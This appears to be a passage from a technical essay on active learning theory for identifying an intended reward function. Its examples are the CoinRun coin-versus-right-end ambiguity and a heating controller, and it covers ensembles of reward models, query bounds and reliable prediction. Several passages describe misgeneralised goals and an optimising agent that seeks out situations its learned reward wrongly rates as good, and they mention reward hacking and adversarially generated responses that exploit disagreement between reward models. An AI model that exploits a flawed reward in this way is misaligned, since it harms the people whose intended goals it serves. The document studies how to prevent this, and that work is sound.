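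In experiments, the method used a standard decision-tree learner and created the rival by switching the label of the leaf that contained x. It saved many labels on network intrusion data but almost none on distinguishing handwritten 3s from 5s. This matches the bound, since the intrusion data contain much less noise.

### Active Cover

Huang, Agarwal and colleagues noted in *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) that existing methods of this kind requested the label of nearly every example on which two good hypotheses disagreed. Their algorithm, Active Cover, makes the query probability inside the region of disagreement as low as it can while still comparing hypotheses reliably.

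The algorithm first finds the region of disagreement with the same kind of rival fit as above. An input is in the region if the rival does almost as well as the current best hypothesis. Outside the region, the algorithm uses the predicted label and never asks. Inside it, the query probability q(x) has to satisfy one condition for each hypothesis h:

the average of 1/q(x), counting only inputs in the region where h differs from the current best hypothesis, must stay below a limit.

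This average controls how much chance affects the comparison of h with the current best hypothesis. The limit is looser for hypotheses that already look bad, because a rough comparison is enough to reject them.

There are as many conditions as hypotheses, so the algorithm can't list them either. But a single call to the training routine finds the hypothesis that violates its condition most. The algorithm adds this hypothesis to a small set, the *cover*, and raises q wherever the new member differs from the current best. It repeats this until no condition fails by more than a small tolerance. The query probability then depends only on the cover:

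q(x) = r/(1 + r), where r = √(μ² + the total weight of the cover members that differ from the current best on x),

and μ is a small number that keeps q above zero inside the region.

The cover helps on problems like the class with the binary digits in the previous section, where most queries could eliminate only one hypothesis. Few cover members disagree with the rest on such inputs, so q stays low, but it rises on inputs that split the good hypotheses evenly. Huang and colleagues show that in a noisy problem of this type, Active Cover makes about √n queries over n inputs, while the earlier algorithms make on the order of n.

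Huang and colleagues ran the first experiments comparing efficient algorithms of this kind. They used 22 two-class data sets of a thousand to a million examples each, and compared an online version of Active Cover, with a cover of fixed size, with four other active learners and a passive one. Each learner went through 80% of a data set in random order and was tested on the remaining 20%. They repeated this nine times and plotted test error against the logarithm of the number of labels, from 10 to 10,240. The table shows how much smaller the area under this curve was than for a passive learner with default settings.

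| Method | Best settings for each data set | Same settings for all |
|---|---|---|
| Active Cover | 16.1% | 7.2% |
| Importance weighting (2010) | 14.7% | 8.6% |
| Importance weighting, margin adapted to the error | 15.5% | 7.6% |
| Always asking inside the region | 15.9% | 9.5% |
| Always asking inside the region, margin adapted to the error | 15.5% | 8.1% |
| Passive learning | 9.5% | 7.2% |

The right-hand column is more realistic, because finding the best settings for a data set requires labels, and active learning is meant to reduce the need for them. In that column, Active Cover loses its advantage over passive learning, and a simpler rule does best. Even with the best settings, the active learners do about equally well after a few hundred labels.

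### Gains only in the constant

Many models predict a probability as well as a label. In *logistic regression*, the chance of a positive label rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as an input crosses a flat boundary. Mussmann and Dasgupta (2022), in *Constants Matter*, studied this model with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and asked how far the learner's error exceeds ν, the error of the best rule. Once the number of labels n is large enough, and leaving out constants, this excess is

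- between d/n and d·log(d)/n with random labels,
- ν·d/n with the best choice of questions.

In both cases, halving the excess takes twice as many labels. Active learning therefore reduces the number of labels by a factor of about 1/ν, as it does in the agnostic case.

The factor 1/ν arises because an input far from the boundary has a nearly certain label, which reveals little about the boundary's position. Only a fraction of about ν of random inputs lie close enough to be informative, and an active learner can choose all its questions from these.

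Answers near the boundary are close to a coin toss here, which corresponds to α = 0.5 in the earlier section on noise. The savings there kept growing as ε shrank. They don't grow here because the passive learner can use the known shape of the probability curve to locate the boundary more efficiently. The lower bound for active learning holds for every query rule, so none can restore the exponential savings.

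### Ensembles that agree too easily

For neural networks, finding even one exact fit is infeasible, and training a competing network for every input would take a great deal of compute. The usual shortcut is to train an *ensemble* of five or ten networks on the same labels from different random starting points, and to request a label where their predictions differ. A version that needs less compute trains several small output layers, called *heads*, on top of one shared network.

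The idea of querying where a few hypotheses disagree goes back to "query by committee", a method from 1992. Its guarantees assume that the committee's members are random draws from the version space. Separately trained networks are not, because training favours some solutions over others. An input's label is undetermined if two networks that fit the existing labels disagree on it, but it may also be undetermined when all the networks agree.

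Suppose one CoinRun training run in a hundred produces an agent that pursues the coin, and the others produce agents that go to the right-hand end. An ensemble of ten such agents then contains no coin-seeker about 90% of the time, and an ensemble of a hundred contains none about 37% of the time. Without a coin-seeker, all the members act the same way on a level where the coin has been moved, so the ensemble never triggers a query about it. When CAL skips a query, the answer follows from the labels it already has, as long as some hypothesis is always right. Agreement within an ensemble doesn't provide that guarantee, because the training runs may have missed the alternative.

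### Training models to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train the members to differ. Their method, DivDis, uses labelled training data and unlabelled inputs from the setting where the model will work. It trains one network with several heads to minimize the sum of three terms:

1. each head's errors on the labelled data;
2. the mutual information between each pair of heads on the unlabelled inputs, which measures how well one head's predictions reveal the other's;
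3. a penalty if a head's mix of labels on the unlabelled inputs strays too far from an expected mix.

The second term pushes the heads towards using different features. Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't do this, because a head could reverse another head's predictions while relying on the same feature. The third term stops a head from giving every new input the same label.

The learner then ranks the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ, requests labels for the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most right. By default, it uses two heads and 16 labels.

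One test used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. In the training data, every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land, so a model could learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. Lee and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. An ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%. Using labels to pick the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%, since neither had learned the right rule. DivDis reached 82.4%. On training data of this kind, it did better with four labels from the new setting than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

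The results were weaker on celebrity portraits, where worst-group accuracy was 55%. A competing method reached 81% when its settings were tuned with group labels, but only 41% without them.

DivDis can separate two rules only if they differ on some of the unlabelled inputs. If every stored CoinRun level has the coin at the far right, nothing in the training objective favours a second head that pursues the coin. With only two heads, the method may also find an irrelevant difference and miss the one that matters.

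### Choosing comparisons for reward models

Developers of language models often train a *reward model* on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. An ensemble of reward models can help decide which comparisons to request. Four studies from 2026 tested this method or closely related ones, with mixed results. All four trained language models of at most nine billion parameters and used another model in place of human labellers.

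*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that disagreement helps. For each prompt, the language model writes 20 responses, and each ensemble member picks the one it scores highest. If a share pⱼ of the members picks response j, the disagreement is the entropy −Σ pⱼ·log(pⱼ), which is zero when all members agree. AERO requests labels for the prompts with high disagreement and lets the ensemble label the rest.

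With one small model, AERO reached a win rate of 15.3% on a standard benchmark using 31,500 labels, while the strongest competitor reached 14.2% using 45,300. With two other models, AERO did about as well as that competitor with at least a third fewer labels. Singhal and colleagues also tested choosing the same share of prompts at random, with everything else unchanged. Choosing by disagreement did better across the range of label budgets in all three runs, so the gain did not come only from requesting fewer labels.

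AERO trains the language model on the ensemble's own labels wherever the members agree, so the language model learns any mistake they share. To limit this risk, AERO never trains the ensemble on these labels.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, got a less favourable result for uncertainty. They chose pairs of responses in several ways and measured the improvement over the starting model:

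| Pair chosen for labelling | Reward-model benchmark | Language-model benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.339 | +0.120 |

They treat differences below 0.02 in the first column of results and 0.008 in the second as insignificant. Choosing the most uncertain pair therefore didn't clearly improve the reward model, and it produced a worse language model than choosing random pairs did. They suggest that comparing two responses of clearly different quality gives a less noisy training signal than comparing two similar ones. A question that separates candidate reward models isn't necessarily a good training example.

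*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that active selection gave little or no gain over random pairs, although each round of selection took about 20 times as long. The selection rule used one model's uncertainty and predicted score gaps, so the study doesn't test ensembles. The rule did keep one small model from losing general ability in some runs.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) matched the results of conventional training on 200,000 labels using fewer than 20,000. The method used ensemble heads to guide the choice of responses, but it also updated its models as labels arrived and changed the training signal, so disagreement among the heads accounts for only part of the gain.

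### Checks to run on an ensemble

A developer can test an ensemble on an ambiguity whose answer is already known, for example by training it on levels with the coin at the far right and checking whether its members disagree once the coin moves. If they don't, the ensemble will probably miss less obvious ambiguities too.

Another check is to add members trained to disagree with the others. The simplest form, the rival fit, forces a model to give one input the other label and measures how much worse it fits the rest. But a large network can often memorise a single exception, so nearly every input would look disputed. It is more informative to train a model to disagree on many unlabelled inputs at once, as DivDis does, and keep it only if it still predicts held-out labelled data well.

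A developer can also search for responses on which reward models disagree. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes Adv-RM, a 2025 method that trains a text generator to write responses on which two reward models disagree as much as possible while one of them still gives a high score.

The developer should label the same number of randomly chosen questions and compare the results to see whether selecting by disagreement helps. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes another control group: prompts with similar average scores, chosen without regard to disagreement. This helps show whether the ensemble finds real ambiguities or just difficult prompts.

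The developer should also label a random sample of the inputs on which all ensemble members agree. If 300 such labels all match the ensemble's answers, the ensemble is wrong on less than 1% of these inputs, with 95% confidence. If the human gets one answer in twenty wrong, about 15 of the 300 labels will contradict even a perfect ensemble. Asking about those inputs again will usually show which contradictions were the human's mistakes. Importance-weighted querying includes a check of this kind because its query probability never falls to zero, whereas Active Cover never requests labels outside its estimated region of disagreement.

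A random sample often misses rare cases. If the coin is out of place in one level in 10,000, a sample of 300 levels has a 3% chance of including such a level. Models trained to disagree are more useful for finding these cases, provided the unlabelled data include some.

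## Counting the questions that separate candidate reward extensions

The CoinRun agent had two candidate reward functions because the coin was always at the right-hand end in training. The same ambiguity arises whenever two things occur together in training but separately later. If we treat each candidate as a hypothesis, we can use the theory to predict how many questions a human must answer to identify the intended one.

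### How one reward function becomes several

An agent's reward function assigns values using the features through which the agent describes the world. When the agent meets new kinds of situation, or describes old ones in more detail, the training feedback may no longer determine what the reward should be. Stuart Armstrong, whose team ran the CoinRun experiment with two candidate reward functions, calls this process *model splintering*. A *candidate reward extension* is a reward function that fits all the training feedback and also covers the new situations.

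Armstrong explains in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) that an old concept sometimes has one real successor and sometimes several. The everyday idea of temperature has at least two, the quantity that physicists define and the sensation of heat. Suppose a heating controller has trained only in still, dry air. "Keep the office at a comfortable temperature" could refer to the thermometer reading or to how warm the room feels, and the two will differ on the first humid or draughty day. If no such day comes, the controller can ignore the difference.

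Incomplete demonstrations can have the same effect. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies robots that learn a reward function from people's demonstrations. A person may neglect a feature because it is physically hard to demonstrate or because they have too much else to attend to. The robot then can't tell how much that feature matters and asks about it.

### An older name for the problem

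In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a system trained on examples of happy people, rated highly, and suffering people, rated poorly. The simplest rule that fits these examples might also give a high rating to mechanical puppets that imitate happiness. Soares concludes that a safe learner must find the ways its training data leave the goal ambiguous and ask its operators about them.

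Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues listed this as a research problem called *inductive ambiguity identification* in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). They wanted a system that recognises when its training data don't determine the right answer and queries the user only when necessary. They cited active learning as related work and compared the disagreement coefficient to a measure of "local ambiguity", but they considered active learning's usual assumptions, such as a very simple hypothesis class, far too strong for general use.

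The order of the questions can matter as much as their number. Soares also warns that a system might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and ask whether people need brains only after the programmers have lost interest. CAL could easily do this, because it queries whichever undecided input comes next.

### Translating the terms

A reward function gives numbers, while the theory needs one of two labels. We can get a label by asking whether an outcome's reward reaches some cut-off, or by asking which of two outcomes has the higher reward. The other terms then translate as follows:

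| In the theory | For the agent |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis, h | The verdicts that follow from one candidate reward function |
| Hypothesis class, H | The list or family of candidates |
| Input, x | A situation, or a pair of outcomes to compare |
| Distribution, D | How often the agent will face each situation or choice |
| Label, y | The human's verdict |
| The hypothesis that is always right, h* | The verdicts that follow from the intended reward function |
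| Error | The share of cases in which a candidate's verdict is wrong |

The last row causes the first difficulty, because error counts wrong verdicts without weighting them by the harm they do. Suppose candidate A misjudges 5% of days, and each mistake causes one unit of discomfort. Candidate B is wrong only on the one day in a thousand when the pipes could freeze, but that mistake causes 1,000 units. B has a fiftieth of A's error but twenty times its average loss. A learner with a target error of 1% would accept B and reject A.

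One remedy is to weight each situation by how bad a mistake there would be. B's weighted error is then 50%, and A's is 2.5%. But as we saw earlier, weights between 1 and λ can multiply θ by up to λ². With weights from 1 to 1,000, the theory may no longer guarantee that active learning saves any questions. The weights also depend on the intended reward function, which the agent doesn't know. It could give each situation the highest weight under any remaining candidate, but it would then need to ask more questions.

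The second difficulty is that different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward, or adding ten to each, changes no comparison, so a learner that asks only for comparisons can treat all such versions as one hypothesis. A harder case is two candidates that agree on the best outcome but rank the second and third differently. CAL would ask about the second and third, although the answer does not affect behaviour as long as the best outcome is available.

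Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, want the learner to get such comparisons right. They criticise earlier work for measuring only the reward lost by choosing the wrong response, because they think a reward model should also rank the other responses correctly. This criticism makes sense for a reward model that will score many kinds of response, but an agent that only carries out its first choice doesn't need the full ranking.

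*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) proposes a measure that suits such an agent better. The agent faces a series of tasks for the same human, and the measure is the number of tasks in which it surprises the human by acting worse than the human would have. Differences between reward functions don't count if they never affect the agent's actions.

An agent that only watches people act has even more trouble telling reward functions apart. As *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, no single experiment can rule out that a person values every outcome equally, because any behaviour would be optimal if they did. Watching them in several tasks narrows the possibilities. Asking them is more direct, because if they say they prefer one outcome to another, they don't value all outcomes equally.

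The agent can save questions by grouping candidates that recommend the same plan. If a thousand candidates recommend only three plans between them, two comparisons are enough to find the human's favourite. But the agent has to keep the individual candidates, because those in the same group may recommend different plans in the next task.

### Sixteen candidates, four questions or fifteen

Suppose the controller has learned which temperatures are comfortable, but humidity, draughts, direct sunlight and fan noise never varied in training. Each of the four may or may not make an otherwise comfortable day uncomfortable, so there are 2⁴ = 16 candidates. The first question is about a humid but otherwise normal day, the second is about a draughty one, and so on. Each answer halves the list, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1. Three questions would not be enough, because three yes-or-no answers have only eight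 possible combinations.

Now suppose the list contains the plain rule "keep the office at 22 degrees" and 15 others that each add a different exception, such as when someone has a fever, paint is drying, or a server is overheating. The controller can test each exception only by asking about that situation. If the plain rule is right, each answer eliminates only one candidate, so the controller needs all 15 questions to rule out every exception.

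| | Four features | Fifteen exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 16 | 16 |
| Questions in the worst case | 4 | 15 |
| Average, if all candidates are equally likely | 4 | 8.4 |
| Information in the first answer | 1 bit | 0.34 bits |
| θ around the plain rule | 4 | 15 |

(The last row counts only the four or fifteen test situations as inputs, all equally likely.)

The second list is a star in the sense of the star number, because each of the plain rule's 15 rivals differs from it in exactly one situation, and that situation is different for each rival. Each question therefore separates the plain rule from only one rival. Dasgupta pictures the plain rule at the centre, with a spoke leading to each rival.

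A longer list of candidates does not necessarily require more questions. If any combination of the 15 exceptions were possible, there would be 32,768 candidates, and the same 15 questions would still identify the right one. Questioning is inefficient with the shorter list because the controller learns little from most answers.

The controller needs only four questions again if it can ask about several situations at once. It first asks whether the plain rule holds in all eight situations on a list. Either answer leaves eight candidates, and the controller can continue with groups of four, two and one. The human has to consider eight situations to answer the first question, which is reasonable for a short list but not for a list of thousands.

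The first list also depends on the controller encountering days on which only one of the four features is present. On a day that is both humid and draughty, the answer "uncomfortable" eliminates only 4 of the 16 candidates. If all four features matter and the 15 possible combinations come up in random order, CAL requires 6.6 questions on average. In the worst order, it requires 15, one for each combination.

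### Comparisons under a linear reward

Many reward models add up features, each with its own weight. With k features φ₁, …, φₖ, the reward of an outcome A is

R(A) = w₁φ₁(A) + … + wₖφₖ(A) = w·φ(A).

The agent can measure the features but has to learn the weights. A human who judges by this reward prefers A to B exactly when

w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0.

The input is the difference between the two outcomes' features, z = φ(A) − φ(B), and the label is the sign of w·z. The classifiers are therefore half-spaces through the origin, a class with VC dimension k.

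With two features, each answer limits the exchange rate between them. Suppose plan A gives two more hours of comfort than plan B and uses three more kilowatt-hours of energy. If the occupant prefers A, an hour of comfort is worth more than 1.5 kilowatt-hours to them. The next question can test another rate, such as 3, so the controller can find the occupant's rate by binary search.

With more features, the results for half-spaces through the centre of a sphere apply. If the differences z point evenly in all directions, θ grows like √k, and Hanneke's bounds put it between 8 and 31 for 100 features. The length of z doesn't matter, because stretching z never changes the sign of w·z. The earlier table for half-spaces with d = 10 therefore also applies to a reward with ten features, where the predicted saving is about sixfold at an error of 0.1%.

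According to Wiener and colleagues, the coefficient θ is within a factor of four of the smaller of π√k and 1/ε. With a thousand features and a target error of 1%, the two are almost equal, so the coefficient no longer guarantees any reduction in labels.

The differences don't have to be uniform. *Sample and Computationally Efficient Learning Algorithms under S-Concave Distributions* (2017) shows that θ is at most on the order of √k·log(1/ε) for every log-concave distribution with equal spread in all directions. The agent can usually create equal spread by rescaling and combining its features. But if a feature, such as whether a pipe bursts, has the same value for both members of 99% of pairs, the differences aren't log-concave. The bound is therefore little help with rare features, which may matter most.

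The way the agent pairs outcomes can also remove the savings. *Active Learning of Halfspaces under a Margin Assumption* (Gonen, Sabato and Shalev-Shwartz, 2011) gives an example, credited to Dasgupta, in which learning a half-space through the origin takes 1/ε labels. The inputs are spaced evenly on a circle that does not surround the origin. The agent would face such inputs if plan A always used exactly one more unit of energy than plan B, while the differences in comfort and noise were spaced evenly on a circle. For each pair, some set of weights would then reverse the verdict on that pair alone, so the agent would face a star again.

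### Why approving or rejecting is harder

A human who approves or rejects a single outcome compares it with a standard the agent doesn't know. If they approve A whenever w·φ(A) ≥ c, the agent has to learn the cut-off c as well as the weights w. The boundary is still flat, but it doesn't have to pass through the origin.

We can restore the earlier form by giving every outcome an extra feature that always equals 1, with weight −c. But every input then has the same value in that coordinate, as in the example with the extra unit of energy. For outcomes spread over a circle, Dasgupta shows that the number of labels needed ranges from about log(1/ε) to about 1/ε, depending on where the boundary lies. If the human rejects one outcome in a thousand, the agent needs about a thousand random questions to find the first rejection. Rejections may be this rare for a well-trained agent, because people approve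 of nearly everything it does.

More features make the search longer. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) considers inputs spread evenly through a ball in k dimensions. With approve-or-reject questions alone, the number needed grows at least like

(1/ε)^((k−1)/(k+1)).

Cutting the target error to a tenth then multiplies the number of questions by about 2.2 for two features and about 6.6 for ten features. As the number of features grows, the multiplier approaches ten, which is the factor for passive learning.

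Comparisons avoid this search because the cut-off cancels out when the agent subtracts one outcome's features from another's. The additional feature, which always equals 1, becomes 0. Dasgupta had already studied what happens when a few inputs with a 0 in that coordinate are mixed in with the others. For the agent and two features, his method works as follows:

1. Use comparisons to find, by binary search, the direction in which the reward increases.
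2. Ask the human to approve or reject the outcomes furthest along in that direction and furthest back.
3. If the two verdicts differ, find the cut-off between them by another binary search.

For a thousand outcomes on a circle, this takes a little over 20 questions instead of as many as a thousand. An agent that can put any two outcomes side by side can create the useful inputs itself, whereas Dasgupta's learner had to wait for them to turn up in its pool.

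The agent also has to choose its comparisons. *The Power of Comparisons* proves that adding comparisons to a random sample doesn't help, because the sample may miss the small rejected region. If the agent must always carry out one of the plans, it can skip the last two steps, because it doesn't need the cut-off to find the best plan.

### Near-ties and the cost of noise

People don't answer comparisons perfectly. A common assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which *OPRIDE* (2026) uses for learning from preferences:

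P(the human prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))).

If the rewards differ by 2, the human picks the better outcome 88% of the time, and the majority of three independent answers is right 96% of the time. If they differ by 0.1, the human is right only 52.5% of the time, and the agent needs about 1,100 answers to reach 95% confidence.

Zhao and Jun study how many answers it takes to get every pair in a pool right under this model, with a linear reward. The main term in their bound is the smallest value, over all ways of dividing the questions among the pairs, of

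the largest ratio, over all pairs, of (variance of the estimated difference in reward) / (true difference)².

They also prove a lower bound for every method that is reliable on all such problems. If the two outcomes in each pair differ in reward by at most 2, the bound is at least 0.84 times the ratio above, times a factor that depends on δ. Their main term is therefore close to the best possible, apart from constants and logarithms. The guarantee assumes that one of the linear reward functions is exactly right and that no pair is an exact tie.

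Their simpler greedy rule resembles disagreement-based learning. For each pair of outcomes, it keeps a confidence interval for the difference in reward. If the interval excludes zero, all plausible reward functions rank the same outcome higher. Among the pairs whose intervals include zero, the rule selects the one whose interval would have to shrink the most to exclude zero.

They compare the greedy rule with one that always asks about the pair with the widest interval. In their example, d pairs each test a different feature. The outcomes differ in reward by 1 in all but one pair, and by ε in the last. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the greedy rule needs d + 1/ε² answers and the other rule needs d/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 200 answers instead of 10,000.

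Half of those 200 answers go to the one pair in which the choice matters least. A simulation in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) shows how many queries near-ties can add. The learner had to get 90% of test pairs right, with the pairs balanced across small and large differences in reward. This took 958 random queries, 563 chosen to provide the most information, or 413 chosen by a rule called Boundary Lookahead. When the test included only pairs whose rewards differed by at least 0.08, Boundary Lookahead needed about 50. An agent that can tolerate small losses may therefore need far fewer questions than these bounds suggest.

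In the same simulation, noisier answers increased the number of queries needed, but also increased the relative advantage of choosing them actively. In the worst-case bounds, by contrast, active learning saves a factor of 1/ν, which shrinks as ν grows.

### Bounds for other kinds of reward function

For reward functions that are not linear, much of the theory relies on the *eluder dimension*. This is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which no value can be reliably predicted from the earlier ones, because two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier inputs but clearly differ on the new one. The list with 15 exceptions has an eluder dimension of 15.

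The eluder dimension allows for the worst order of inputs, so it can be much larger than the star number. For temperature thresholds and a thousand days, the star number is 2 and the eluder dimension is 1,000. The worst order is the steadily warming spring from the section on CAL, where the learner has to ask about every day. If the same days come in random order, it asks only about 14 questions.

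*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023) uses the eluder dimension to bound how many comparisons a learner requests while acting. The paper suggests that a version of the disagreement coefficient could replace the eluder dimension when situations arrive at random, and that this would usually give a smaller bound. This fits the threshold example, where the coefficient is only 2.

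When one outcome is much better than another, people almost always choose it, so comparisons reveal little about the size of the gap. The standard eluder dimension grows as this gap widens. Earlier work therefore measured it only over a suitable subset of the functions. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) instead introduces a version designed for preference feedback, and shows that learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly.

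Less is known about how many demonstrations it takes to separate a list of candidates. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits the first lower bound to Komanduru and Honorio (2021), who considered a finite set of clearly separated reward functions. It adds that all earlier theory of this kind assumed a perfectly rational expert. Such an expert always chooses the best action, so observing one choice in each situation is enough to identify the best action there.

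All these bounds assume that the human considers every feature that matters. If they overlook one, they answer as though the two outcomes did not differ on that feature, and asking again may not help. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives each feature its own attention weight for each question. A weight of zero removes the feature from the model of the human's answer. The robot first predicts which features the human will consider, then picks the question whose answer should be most informative about the reward. If that prediction is wrong, the robot will still misread the answer.

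### When the intended reward is not on the list

Suppose the CoinRun agent considers only candidates of the form "rewarded once the agent is at least a fraction t of the way to the right". It asks about pictures that show it at different positions, with the coin somewhere else, and the human correctly answers "not rewarded" each time. After halving the range of t ten times, the agent concludes that it is rewarded only in the last 0.1% of the level. This conclusion fits every answer, but none of the questions was about the coin.

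A missing candidate can also make a correct answer misleading. In the example with four features, suppose the occupant also dislikes paint fumes, which the controller can't detect and which are present on 2% of days. If the controller's question about sunlight falls on such a day, the occupant says "uncomfortable", and the controller concludes that the occupant dislikes sunlight. If the occupant doesn't mind sunlight and 30% of days are sunny, the controller then misjudges nearly all sunny days, although the best candidate is wrong on at most 2% of all days. The chance that at least one of the four questions falls on a day with fumes is about 8%.

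A learner that tolerates contradictions can still look for the best candidate on the list, but it may need many more answers. This can take about 1/ε² questions even with two candidates and a human who never changes their mind, as in the example with the list of coin tosses. The guarantees are also weak for a learner that must either be right or admit that it doesn't know. According to Taylor and colleagues, one such method that allows for a missing hypothesis may need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of features, even for linear functions.

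When the agent shows the human one picture for each candidate, it can include the option "neither" so that the human can point out the omission. The random checks suggested earlier for ensembles can also reveal that the whole list is wrong.

Sometimes the human has no settled answer. An occupant who has never distinguished between the thermometer reading and how warm the room feels may have to decide which one the controller should follow, rather than report a preference they already have. If their answers vary when the agent asks again, more questions of the same kind won't determine which one to follow.

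### Choosing which candidates to propose

It is usually better to include a doubtful candidate than to leave it out. If the agent's questions split the list evenly, doubling the number of candidates adds only one question, while leaving out the intended reward function can make all the answers misleading. Many separate exceptions are more of a problem, because each one can add a question.

The agent can reduce that number by looking for reasons that several exceptions share. The exceptions for a fever, drying paint and an overheating server might follow from a few principles, such as protecting health and protecting equipment. If four independent principles generate all the plausible exceptions, four questions can be enough. But the principles may not generate the exception that the designers intended, so the agent should also test a few exceptions directly.

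For a finite list, the agent can work out how many questions it will need before it asks any. For each candidate, it assumes that candidate is the intended one and runs its query rule on the answers that candidate implies. Each of the 16 runs takes four questions for the four features, while the runs for the 15 exceptions take between 1 and 15. If the longest run is too long for the human, the agent can propose group questions or look for better test situations.

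If the human will answer only five questions about the 15 exceptions, the agent should ask about the five where a mistake would do the most expected harm. It can estimate this by multiplying the probability that each exception is intended by how often the situation occurs and how much harm the plain rule would then do. In Soares's example, the agent would ask about brains before wind, provided it already has a rough idea of how much each could matter.

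## When the agent meets situations unlike those it asked about

All the label counts so far assume that the learner will face the same distribution D that supplied its questions. The error ε, the disagreement coefficient θ and the pool of unlabelled inputs all refer to D. Even learners that must give verdicts while still learning rely on this assumption. *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* (Huang, Salgia and Zhao, 2019) describes one such learner. On average, it makes less than half a mistake more in total than the best possible rule, however long the stream of inputs, but every input must be an independent draw from one fixed distribution.

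An agent that acts on what it has learned breaks this assumption, because its actions help determine which situations it meets next.

### A rare error that the agent seeks out

Suppose the heating controller has learned the rule "fine between a and b" from old temperature records. The occupant's true lower limit is 20 degrees, but the controller's estimate is 19.8. Only one recorded day in a thousand fell between the two, so the rule has an error of 0.1%. The controller then takes over the heating, with instructions to save energy. Every winter day it heats the office to 19.8 degrees, the lowest temperature its rule allows, and the occupant is cold.

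The rule hasn't changed, but the controller now spends the whole winter in the narrow range where the rule is wrong. If it had settled on 20.2 degrees instead, the error on the old records could have been just as small, and the only harm would have been a little wasted energy. An optimising agent seeks out situations it wrongly approves of and avoids those it wrongly rejects.

The same thing happens when an agent chooses among many plans. Suppose it draws plans from D, scores each with its learned reward function and carries out the one with the highest score. One plan in a thousand is bad but gets a higher score than any good plan. The chance that the agent carries out a bad plan is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ for n plans:

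| Plans the agent compares | Chance that it picks a bad one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

This is the worst case. A reward function's mistakes may instead be small, or may be underestimates, but we can't tell from the error rate under D which kind they are.

A limit on how far the agent can shift the distribution restores some of the guarantee. If no set of situations becomes more than λ times as likely as it was under D, an error of ε can grow to at most λε. To stay below 1% after a thousandfold shift, the learner needs an error of 0.001% under D. Exponential savings are very valuable here because a binary search for a threshold needs only about ten more questions to get from 1% to 0.001%, whereas a passive learner needs about a thousand times as many labels. The pool must also be large enough to contain such rare situations,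 and ten years of daily records would be too few.

### Verdicts that stay correct

If the intended reward function is among the candidates and every answer was correct, any verdict that all remaining candidates agree on is right, just like the labels CAL infers. This part of the theory doesn't depend on D, so it holds for every input, however unlikely it was during training.

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, design learners that attach a guarantee to individual predictions on inputs where all the hypotheses that fit the answers agree. No learner can safely give a guarantee on other inputs, because when two of these hypotheses disagree, either could be the true one.

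The controller can use this to save energy without making the occupant cold. Suppose the lower limits that fit all the answers run from 19.7 to 20.1 degrees. The controller went wrong earlier by picking one of these limits and discarding the rest. If it keeps them all and heats to 20.1 degrees, the occupant is comfortable every day, and the room is only a tenth of a degree warmer than it needs to be. An agent can optimise without restraint as long as it stays within situations that are acceptable under every remaining candidate.

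The guarantee can also cover disturbed inputs. If something near the thermometer could shift its reading by less than half a degree, a reading of 20.6 still guarantees that the office is warm enough. Balcan and colleagues show how to calculate the largest disturbance that each prediction can withstand, and prove that no learner can guarantee more.

All of this assumes that the intended reward function is on the list, and optimisation makes that less likely to hold. Suppose the occupant also dislikes dry air, which the controller can't measure and which was rare in the old records. Heating dries the air, so the controller may create situations that none of its candidates account for. They would all wrongly rate 20.1 degrees as good. An agent that relies on an ensemble may also miss disagreements, as we saw earlier.

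### Answering only when certain

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the cautious strategy in 2010 under the name *perfect selective classification*. The learner may decline to answer, but whenever it does answer, it must be right with certainty. Its *coverage* is the share of inputs that it answers. The best strategy is to answer exactly when all consistent hypotheses agree, so the highest possible coverage is

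1 − P(DIS(V)).

As Hanneke notes, CAL uses the same test. It requests a label on the inputs where a perfect selective classifier abstains, so the chance of a request equals the chance of abstaining. In the example with the thousand days, the chance of a question at draw m was about 2/m. A selective classifier that has seen 99 labelled days therefore abstains on about 2% of new ones, and after 999 labelled days from a much larger pool, on about 0.2%.

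The two lines of work also share their main measure, the version space compression set size, n̂. El-Yaniv and Wiener introduced it for selective classification, and Wiener and colleagues later used it for active learning. A problem that is hard for CAL, such as one with an occupant who is never comfortable, is therefore hard for selective classification too.

When the distribution changes, an agent that asks whenever its candidate reward functions disagree still gives correct answers, but its coverage can fall to zero, so it asks more questions. In the CoinRun training levels, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" always agree, so coverage is 100%. If every new level requires the agent to choose between the coin and the right-hand end, coverage is 0% until a human answers one question.

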